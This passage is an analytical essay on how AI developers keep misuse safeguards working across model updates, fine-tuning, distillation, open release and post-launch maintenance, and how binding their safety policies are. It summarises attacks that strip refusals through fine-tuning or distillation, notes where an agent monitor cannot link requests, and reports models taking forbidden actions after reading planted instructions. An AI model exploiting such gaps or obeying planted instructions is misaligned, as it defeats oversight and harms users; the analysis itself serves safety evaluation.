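| Text classifiers | Still work | Absent | Users can switch them off |
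| Account checks and bans | Still work | Absent | Absent |

### When a later version needs new tests

Full tests for dangerous capabilities take a lot of expert time, so companies don't repeat them for every update. They need a rule for deciding which updates require new tests.

Google fully reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Staff check for such changes after post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior once it has learned from a large body of data. They look at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run a lighter version of the early warning evaluations.

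The second part of the test saves effort, since a model that has only become better at translation doesn't need new biology tests. But Google has to judge whether a dangerous skill has improved before running the full tests that would measure it. General benchmarks could miss a jump in a narrow skill, so Google may not notice one unless staff choose to run the lighter tests.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set numerical thresholds instead. A model needed comprehensive testing if automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing, so tripling both the computing and the efficiency of the methods increases it ninefold. Anthropic used time for the second threshold because it had no precise way to estimate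 the effect of those improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment sooner, but otherwise a model below both thresholds needed no further testing.

Anthropic originally set the interval between tests at three months. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round three days late and that the extra time had made the tests better. It then doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That is a fair reason, though a longer interval also gives untested improvements more time to build up.

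Suppose a company releases an update every six weeks, and each one adds 1.5 times the effective compute of the version before:

| Update | Weeks since the last full assessment | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 2 | 12 | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| 3 | 18 | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| 4 | 24 | 1.5× | 5.1× |

If the company compared each update only with the previous version, none would reach the fourfold trigger. After ten updates of 1.5 times each, the model would have about 58 times the original effective compute without another full assessment. Anthropic avoided this by comparing each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so the fourth update would trigger new tests. Google also measures change from the last fully assessed checkpoint.

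The third update still reaches the public with 3.4 times the effective compute and no new assessment. This is safe only if the first round of tests included a large enough buffer below the capability threshold. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, but in 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one subject weren't designed to establish it, and that its techniques couldn't predict such buffers with confidence. So although the fourfold trigger was easy to check, nobody knew very precisely how much more dangerous a model could become before reaching it.

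The main sections of Anthropic's current policy do not include these numbers. The company publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its public models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Because the comparison is with models already analysed, the effects of small updates still add up, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

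OpenAI made a similar change. Its 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Its 2025 framework instead covers updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A company has to test an update to learn that it is unexpectedly capable, so this rule works only if the company already does some routine testing.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, adds a more promising idea. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. For a biology safeguard, one condition might be that the model can complete a long laboratory plan without repeated questions. Because each condition is tied to the reasons for accepting a particular risk, checking it may reveal a dangerous update that a general measure of capability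 would miss.

### Monitors that no longer fit the model

A probe's learned weights suit the model it was trained on, which is why OpenAI retrains its activation classifiers for each model. If further training changes the activations, the same request can receive a different score. Suppose a request for weapons help scored 2 on the old model, which the probe converts to an 88% probability of harm. If it scores −0.5 on the updated model, the probability falls to 38%, and a probe with a 50% cut-off would now let it through.

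*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often probes fail after a model changes. Duan trained probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and cases where the model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes. Accuracy was the chance that a probe scores a random example of what it is meant to detect higher than a random example of something else.

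| Change to the model | Cases where accuracy fell by at least 0.05 | Cases where accuracy ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights with less precision) | 1–3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning added weights on a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Across all the changes, accuracy fell this much in 57% of cases for the privacy probes, 36% for the harmful-request probes and 8% for the refusal probes. A developer therefore can't check one monitor and assume that the others still work.

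Duan fixed all 111 cases that needed repair by realigning the activations after fine-tuning with those from before, without any new labelled examples. The information the probes needed had mostly survived but had moved within the activations. However, the models had only about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a frontier developer's post-training may change a model more than these small adjustments did. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning, which seems a sensible minimum.

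*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a low-effort check that needs no new labels. The developer runs harmless prompts through the updated model and counts how many the old probe scores above its old cut-off. A sudden rise would mean more false alarms. To find out whether the probe has started to miss attacks, the developer should also run harmful prompts that it has kept private. The study assumes that a developer replaces a model and keeps the old probe, but it doesn't show that any company has done so.

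It is also unclear how well these monitors work in new settings. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents a probe built for one model and one cyber policy, and does not establish whether its results transfer to other deployed systems.

### Sibling models and new products

OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card. It rated both High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra. Because it matched safeguards to each model's tested ability rather than its family, it gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models.

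The cyber tests support this decision. On OpenAI's set of recent browser flaws, Astra took control in up to 31.5% of attempts, while Sol did so in 5.5% and Luna in none. In a test of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to isolate its models, Astra succeeded on ten, and Sol and Luna succeeded on one each. Sol scored 81.7% on the older ExploitBench, though contamination may have inflated that score too. A company that used only the older test might have judged Sol to be much closer to Astra in capability.

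The biology results are a reason not to assume that a smaller model is weaker at everything. Sol scored slightly higher than Astra on two of OpenAI's four tests for Critical biological capability, but stayed below every cut-off. OpenAI didn't run these tests on Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. Luna is probably below the Critical cut-offs too, but the High tests are an imperfect guide because they mostly cover laboratory knowledge, while the Critical tests cover biological design.

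Good conduct didn't fully carry over between models either. In one test, models doing a browsing task could find a message board with instructions to do something improper, such as reveal private information. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol took a forbidden action 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol did so 11% of the time, and Astra and Luna never did. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's evidence that Astra respects limits would have overestimated how well GPT-6 Sol respects them.

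Dots, the always-on agents, are a different case because they run on Astra itself. Each has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and can follow up on work through email, text messages and Slack. OpenAI treated Dots as a new deployment and prepared a separate summary of its safeguards.

The safeguards against misuse worked about as well in Dots as in Codex, OpenAI's coding app. OpenAI's system blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in each. For high-risk cyber activity, it blocked 87.5% in Dots and 85% in Codex. In another test, OpenAI sent Dots 16,600 malicious emails among thousands of ordinary ones, and none of the attacks succeeded.

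Dots committed breaches more often over longer chains of tasks, a problem that shorter tests would have missed. OpenAI gave them related tasks in which their permissions often changed, sometimes without notice. Moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches, and giving the model more room to reason reduced the problem on the longer chain. But an always-on agent may handle far more than a dozen tasks, so this result matters more for Dots than for Astra in an ordinary chat.

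### Fine-tuning by customers

A customer who fine-tunes a model provides examples of the answers they want, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests was also learned in training and depends on the same weights. Fine-tuning can weaken that tendency if the examples show the model complying with dangerous requests, or even if they include no requests that should be refused.

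Very little fine-tuning may be enough to weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, though less severely. A bank that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions could therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

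A provider can inspect a customer's training data and test the finished model before letting the customer use it. OpenAI screened training data with automated moderation when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023. These checks catch careless customers and crude attacks, but a more skilled attacker can get past both. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) assembled training data in which every example looked harmless. GPT-4 fine-tuned on this data followed disguised harmful instructions 99% of the time, while appearing safe in ordinary tests.

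The provider still hosts the model after a customer fine-tunes it, so its text classifiers and account bans keep working. These safeguards need to be good enough to prevent misuse even if the model no longer refuses harmful requests, because the provider can't be sure how the customer's training has changed it. If they aren't, the safer choice is not to offer fine-tuning on a model with a critical capability.

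OpenAI's 2025 framework lists fine-tuning among the changes that can require a new review, if offering it makes the existing reports on a model's capabilities or safeguards out of date. The company would then review the decision to offer fine-tuning, but not necessarily each version that customers make. Under the framework, if OpenAI itself fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model below the High level, the resulting model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable.

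Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company's 2025 framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he welcomed the update overall. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI had planned to test versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. The 2025 framework mentions fine-tuning as a way to test a model whose weights OpenAI will release. Adler's criticism seems right for hosted models that customers can fine-tune, since those customers can do some of what someone with the weights can do.

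### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and they can then test the new model and apply their usual safeguards to it.

An outsider who distils a hosted model into a new one copies some of the original's skill without its safeguards. The classifiers, account checks and monitors stay with the original developer. The new model learns to refuse only if its training data includes refusals, and the outsider can delete those before training.

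The original model's safeguards still limit what an outsider can copy directly. The public version of Astra almost never writes exploits, so its answers contain few examples of them. But they do contain a lot of good programming and reasoning, which the outsider can combine with material on exploits from elsewhere. Blocking dangerous answers therefore slows the spread of the dangerous skill, but it doesn't stop the spread of the general abilities that support it.

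On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, before the advisory. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

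Each side benefits if its own account is believed, and outsiders can't easily determine how much of a model's ability came from another company's answers. That matters less for safeguards than whether the resulting model has a critical capability, which testers can check without knowing the capability's source. Anthropic has classifiers designed to detect attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities, but a distiller can spread its questions over many accounts, much as an attacker can split up a cyber operation.

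### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't undo the release, and its classifiers and account bans don't cover the copies that other people run. So before release, the developer needs to test what the model could do after someone has tried hard to make it dangerous.

OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then tried to maximize its dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges.

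Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it was not a substantial advance on them. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level and released it.

This is much better evidence than a test of the model's refusals, since the researchers removed those in their first step. OpenAI also had better training tools and more expertise than most attackers would have. But the argument holds only because gpt-oss was too weak to be very dangerous. The same test on a model like Astra would most likely show that OpenAI shouldn't publish the weights.

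The result also becomes less reliable over time. An attacker can fine-tune the same weights years later with better methods, or connect the model to tools that didn't exist in 2025. The developer can't add safeguards by then, so it has to leave a large enough safety margin at release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the training data for terms linked to biological threats, then used a classifier to decide which flagged documents to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

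The filtered models had much less knowledge of the topics the researchers used as stand-ins for biological threats, and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. The models were substantially resistant to up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as resistant as models treated with existing methods for suppressing knowledge after it has been learned.

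Refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous material it has learned, and a little more training can reverse that. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find the right documents and pay for more training to teach it from scratch.

The main weakness is that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was given to them, for example through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right scientific papers could ask the model to explain and apply them. Filtering therefore probably protects better against novices, who don't know what to look for, than against trained biologists. It may also become less useful as models get better at working with unfamiliar documents.

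Filtering also depends on good labels. The model can still learn from a dangerous document that the filter misses, and it may lose useful science if the filter removes a document by mistake. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They kept the documents but directed what the model learned from them into a separate set of weights, which they could then remove. They tested this on biology knowledge in a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their method kept more useful knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of biology removed. Restoring the biology also took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common unlearning method.

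Neither study shows that the approach works on a frontier model. The approach also looks harder to apply to cybersecurity than to biology. A developer can leave many papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data without making a model worse at most things, but finding and exploiting software flaws draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers.

### Google's exception for open release

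Google's framework allows it to publish the weights of a model at a critical level. Before releasing such a model, Google must judge that the risk remaining after deployment mitigations is acceptable. It must also either protect the weights adequately against theft or decide that the "benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Some exception is necessary because nobody can publish a model's weights and also guard them against theft. The first condition still applies, but people who have the weights can remove the safeguards. If Google accounts for this, a model at a critical level could meet the condition only if the risk would be acceptable with almost no safeguards.

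Google could still argue that similar models with weak safeguards are already public, so one more adds little risk. This may be true of a particular release, but if every developer reasons this way, each new open model becomes a reason to publish the next, and the total risk can grow even if each release seems to add little.

The framework doesn't explain how to compare the benefits with the risks, or whose benefits count. The exception also covers models that could fully automate the work of Google's own AI researchers. Google otherwise recommends exceptional security for these models, because someone with the weights and enough computing power might quickly reach abilities far beyond the other critical levels.

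Google would have a stronger case for using the exception if it first ran a worst-case test like OpenAI's and published its reasoning. It would also have to account for what people could do with the weights later.

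## Keeping safeguards working after release

The developer of a hosted model can keep repairing its safeguards for as long as people use it. The developer has to do this because the evidence supporting the release weakens over time, even if nobody changes the model.

### Why approval goes out of date

Tests before a release measure how long skilled people need to find a jailbreak. Once someone publishes one, the next attacker needs almost no time. The software around a model also improves, so a few months after release attackers can connect the same model to better tools. OpenAI accepts that such progress makes its measurements of a model's ability less certain.

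The developer also has its own reasons to relax the safeguards. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and planned to keep adjusting them. According to eWeek, OpenAI won't pass the cost of its safety monitoring directly to customers, so it has a financial reason to make that monitoring cheaper.

False alarms get more attention than missed attacks because the people affected complain. Suppose a service receives a million harmless security requests a week and 100 harmful ones, and its developer can choose between two settings for a classifier (the numbers are invented):

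| Setting | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50,000 | 95 | 5 |
| Relaxed | 10,000 | 85 | 15 |

The relaxed setting avoids blocking 40,000 harmless requests a week, and users will probably notice. It also triples the number of harmful requests that get through, but the developer learns about those only if something else catches them. Moving the classifier's cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while retraining it on better examples can reduce both. A customer who gets fewer refusals can't tell whether the developer retrained the classifier or moved the cut-off.

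### From detection to repair

A user without trusted access might keep asking Astra to combine several exploits into one attack until they find a jailbreak that works. OpenAI might learn about this from its monitors, an employee, another user, a regulator or the press. Anthropic planned in 2024 to have a small, cheap model scan finished conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model.

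The next step is to investigate the account. One request for an exploit proves little, since defenders ask for exploits too. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for flaws on a large scale. An account that reaches a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a review by a person. Depending on the product and the circumstances, OpenAI can then:

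- monitor the account more closely;
- move it to stricter blocking;
- prompt the user to apply for trusted access;
- cut off its access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities;
- suspend or ban it.

The milder measures let OpenAI act before it is sure a user is an attacker, because a week of stricter blocking harms a defender much less than a ban would. When a business labels its requests by end user, OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the business's other users. OpenAI still calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", and a banned attacker can try to open another account.

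A ban also leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else, so staff need to reproduce it. They need the whole exchange to do that, which is why OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit theirs. Staff can then test whether the jailbreak works on other requests and how much of the model's ability it preserves, and so judge how urgent the repair is.

OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme to investigate and fix new jailbreaks. Its description of the programme omits the usual repair time, although a safety case may depend on that figure. In the worked example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer had a month. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company is creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports day and night. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cripple power grids, it will start deploying preliminary measures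 as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

When a new attack gets past a safeguard, the usual fix is to retrain a classifier on that attack. Anthropic's 2024 plan for cases where retraining takes too long was to adjust the model's instructions to reinforce its limits. This is quick, but it relies on the same model whose limits the attacker has just bypassed.

Retraining can also reopen old weaknesses because it changes how the classifier scores everything, so developers rerun earlier attacks after a repair. When OpenAI did this before releasing Astra, it found "no material regressions" on the old jailbreaks it tried. The check should also include harmless requests, because a repair that stops a jailbreak may also block a lot of ordinary work.

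Finally, someone has to decide whether the argument for release still holds. After release, Google may update its safety case, risk assessment or safeguards based on what it learns, including from incidents. Material updates to a safety case go back to an internal governance body for review.

This rule makes it harder for the people who maintain the safeguards to rewrite the case for release on their own. But the review begins only after someone at Google decides that the safety case needs a material update. Google sets no deadline for that decision and doesn't say whether it would restrict the model during the review.

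### Where Astra's monitoring is incomplete

A developer can respond only to what it notices, and coverage can depend on how customers connect to the model. Astra's misalignment monitor, which looks for an agent exceeding its instructions, works differently across OpenAI's products:

| How people use Astra | Does the monitor check it? | Can the monitor stop the work? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes, and in some cases the user can resume |
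| Responses API, with saved reasoning or a continuous connection | Yes | Yes, but the user can't resume |
| Responses API, with neither | Yes, but without linking the requests | No, it can only send an alert |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

Customers use the two APIs to connect their own software to the model. In the third row, nothing identifies requests as parts of one conversation. An agent might copy a customer database in one request and upload it somewhere in another. Each step could look routine, and OpenAI can't join them into a full record of the task. Alerts reach a customer's security team only if the customer has set them up, so a small firm might never see one.

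OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to Chat Completions because that interface doesn't let Astra reason and use tools at the same time. This limit probably makes Astra a less capable agent there, but a customer's software could still carry out whatever the model writes. In its developer guide, OpenAI tells customers moving from an older model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to switch to the Responses API if their software calls tools through Chat Completions. For Astra, the same switch would bring an agent under the monitor, but the way the customer set up the connection would determine whether the monitor could stop the agent.

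The gap concerns the model's own conduct. OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor look for dangerous requests and answers. They cover all conversations, so an attacker can't avoid them by choosing Chat Completions.

### Safeguards that changed after launch

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards at least three times in the two months after the model's release on 9 June 2026. First, it let users see when a safeguard against using Fable to develop other frontier language models was operating, after criticism that this had been hidden. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but warned that users might get more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Hidden safeguards are a problem for testers as well as customers, because a tester may mistake a restricted answer for the best the model can do.

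Anthropic made the second change after Amazon researchers used a jailbreak to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The jailbreak led the US government to restrict the model. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards blocked as a precaution. It still tightened the safeguards by adding a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

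We can infer little from that figure about other techniques. Anthropic also admitted that the classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but didn't say how many more. There is little outside evidence either. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, relied on Anthropic's account of tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI's researchers reportedly found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic says they thought this of both the old and the new safeguards, so their verdict doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

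The third change, the August update, loosened the biology safeguards. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company on the new rules. Its tests had shown that Fable could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, so the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses matters a great deal.

The company gave a figure for the improvement each time but described the downside only in words. When it tightened the cyber safeguards, it reported the share of attacks blocked but not the increase in false alarms. It also reported how much blocked requests fell after it loosened the biology safeguards, without giving the change in missed attacks. To judge either decision, readers need figures for both the improvement and the downside, before and after the change.

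In August, OpenAI set up Daybreak Blue, which loosened its safeguards for approved defenders. They get more dual-use help from GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the highest-risk requests. In September, OpenAI reported that this access raised Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% for proof-of-concept exploits and from 8% to 66% for red-teaming. These figures measure how much defenders gained, but to judge the risk, outsiders would also need to know how often approved users had tried to misuse the model or had their accounts stolen.

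### What outsiders can check

Some of this maintenance leaves a public record. Astra's system card has a dated change log, with six entries between 9 and 29 September 2026. Among other changes, OpenAI corrected some health scores after finding a mistake in how it had run the test, and removed a chart it thought was confusing. It also revised several alignment tests and published the new results beside the old ones. In the test with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attempted attacks at maximum reasoning effort was 56% in the first version and 59.6% in the revised one.

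None of the six entries describes a change to Astra's safeguards against misuse, even though OpenAI had said it would keep adjusting them. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI made no important changes in that time or didn't record them there. Old scores may also no longer apply to the model people are using. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models can come from later versions than those it first launched.

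Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover the argument for keeping its models available as well as the individual safeguards. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report and has had to approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic also refined its rules for updating its assessment of individual models' risks between reports. Without these updates, a company could loosen a safeguard just after one report and not have to account for it publicly for months.

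Outsiders can also repeat their own tests, but small changes are hard to detect. OpenAI's estimate that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised cyber requests had a margin of error of about three percentage points. In a second test of the same size with new prompts, the rate would have to fall by roughly four points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A developer could weaken a safeguard by less than that every month, and each monthly comparison would look normal. Testers should therefore compare each result with the one from launch as well as the previous one.

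Governments may see more of a company's safeguards than the public does. Anthropic has promised to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. The public mostly can't see the cut-offs a classifier uses, which jailbreaks have been reported to a company but not yet fixed, or how long fixes took. OpenAI says its thresholds for acting against accounts differ between products and will keep changing.

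### When to reopen a release decision

A new jailbreak shouldn't reopen the decision by itself. Developers expect people to find some, and a sound safety case allows for them. The decision needs another look when something undermines an assumption that the case relied on. OpenAI already records foreseeable conditions of this kind when it accepts a risk. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the list should include at least these:

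| Event | Assumption it undermines |
|---|---|
| Staff can't fix a serious universal jailbreak within the time the safety case allows | The developer can repair failures before attackers finish their work |
| Investigators find a serious attack that used the model, or far more attempts than expected | Few people will try, and the safeguards will stop or delay them |
| New tools or methods let the model do much more than it did in tests | The capability tests still describe the model |
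| The developer loosens a safeguard, or finds that a monitor doesn't cover an important use | The safeguards in use are the ones that testers examined |
| Attackers take over trusted accounts, or the identity checks prove faulty | Only suitable people have the full capability |
| The model takes a harmful action that nobody authorised | It behaves in real use as it did in tests |
| The developer replaces the weaker stand-in model with a more capable one | Blocked requests go to a model that can't give dangerous help |

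For some of these events, the developer should restrict the model before the review is complete. For instance, if a universal cyber jailbreak is spreading, the developer could send all advanced security requests to a weaker model while staff work on a fix, and most customers would barely notice.

Developers need to prepare such partial restrictions in advance. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to suspend both models for everyone.

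## Judging how firmly a developer is bound by its own policy

In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a government order. Such orders are unusual, so holding back a dangerous model usually depends on the developer's own policy, which the developer writes, interprets and can rewrite. Some policies still bind a company more tightly than others, and readers can see much of the difference in the wording.

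### Six questions to ask about a commitment

Suppose one company promises to "apply strong safeguards to dangerous models", and another promises not to release any model that scores above 50% on a named test until an outside team has spent 500 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. The second company also promises to give a year's notice before changing this rule, whatever its rivals do. Nobody could prove that the first company had broken its promise, but a reporter with the test score and the outside team's timesheet could show that the second had.

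These questions help to show how much a promise is worth:

1. Does the policy define the trigger clearly enough for outsiders to tell when a model has reached it?
2. Does it specify the safeguard the model then needs?
3. Who judges whether the company has met the requirement?
4. Can the company change the rule, and how quickly?
5. Do rivals' actions release the company from it?
6. Does anyone outside the company check?

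The table applies them to safeguards against misuse, with biological weapons as the example for the trigger. The quotations come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and OpenAI's announcement of it, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
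| Safeguard | Classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Whatever will "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Whatever brings the risk to an "acceptable level" |
| Judge | Two executives make "the ultimate determination" | Leaders "can approve or reject" internal advice | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Changes | Allowed with the board's approval; a "living document" | Allowed; a "living document" | Allowed; "We may change our approach over time" |
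| Rivals | Don't release it from existing protections, but it "cannot commit" to stronger ones alone | "We may adjust our requirements" | Their weak safeguards can make the added risk "likely low" |
| Outside check | Yearly, on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" | Outside experts "inform these efforts" | "May engage relevant external actors" |

Anthropic is the most specific about safeguards, because it names an existing system that testers could compare with a later one. All three companies describe the trigger in terms open to dispute, and they make the final judgement themselves.

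The fourth question matters most, because a company that can freely change its policy can avoid any requirement in it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process is a real hurdle, but the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so in principle it could relax a rule and release a model under the new rule on the same day.

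Anthropic's outside checks are also limited. The yearly review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were safe. The policy requires outside experts to review a Risk Report only if it covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so they may publish their criticism after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

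### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic probably had the firmest rule of the three. Under version 2.2 of its policy, if a model needed the stronger protections and the company couldn't provide them at once, it had to reduce the risk in the meantime. It could start with temporary measures, such as blocking answers or using a weaker model for one subject. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was the security of the weights, it would delete them. It would also pause training of equally capable models until it had met the security standard.

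This rule still had gaps, because Anthropic had never defined the protections for the next level up. A developer's promise to pause until it meets an undefined standard could turn out to be very strict or very easy to keep, depending on how the developer later defines the standard. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the higher standards to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

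The policy also had an escape clause, which broadened over time. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, covered the much more likely case of another developer passing, or being about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

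Anthropic also changed other requirements as its models approached them. In its original policy, it promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, saying that it added needless complexity. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger protections, it narrowed their security requirements to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that many people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but a rule is much less useful if the company revises it just as it starts to apply.

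### Why Anthropic gave it up

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with two lists: its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies can't achieve alone what they could achieve together. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one company pauses development to build safeguards and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that paused also loses influence on policy and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

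Anthropic also gave practical reasons, saying that its ambiguous test results made a weak case for asking others to act and that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It gave security strong enough to stop the most capable states as an example of a requirement that one company might be unable to meet alone. The research organisation RAND had judged such security "currently not possible" and thought that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

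GovAI also describes the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since the admission could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how this could matter. The old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case about the risk of misaligned behaviour once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold.

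The collective action argument is good if rivals would carry on and if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer. Neither is easy to verify, and Anthropic earns a lot of money by staying at the frontier. A pause might also change what others do. GovAI points out that it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted governments or other companies to act. Anthropic is unlikely to get the same reaction by calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report while defending a release.

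### What Anthropic still promises

For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections. Alongside that promise, it says it expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the industry but "cannot make guarantees".

These statements are compatible because the company promises to maintain its protections but refuses to guarantee the result. Similarly, a landlord can promise to keep a lock at least as good as the present one without guaranteeing that nobody will break in. But protections that stay the same become less effective as attackers improve. Suppose that skilled attackers need 100 hours to get past a classifier, and better tools halve this time every six months. After two years they need about six hours, even though the company has maintained the protection it promised.

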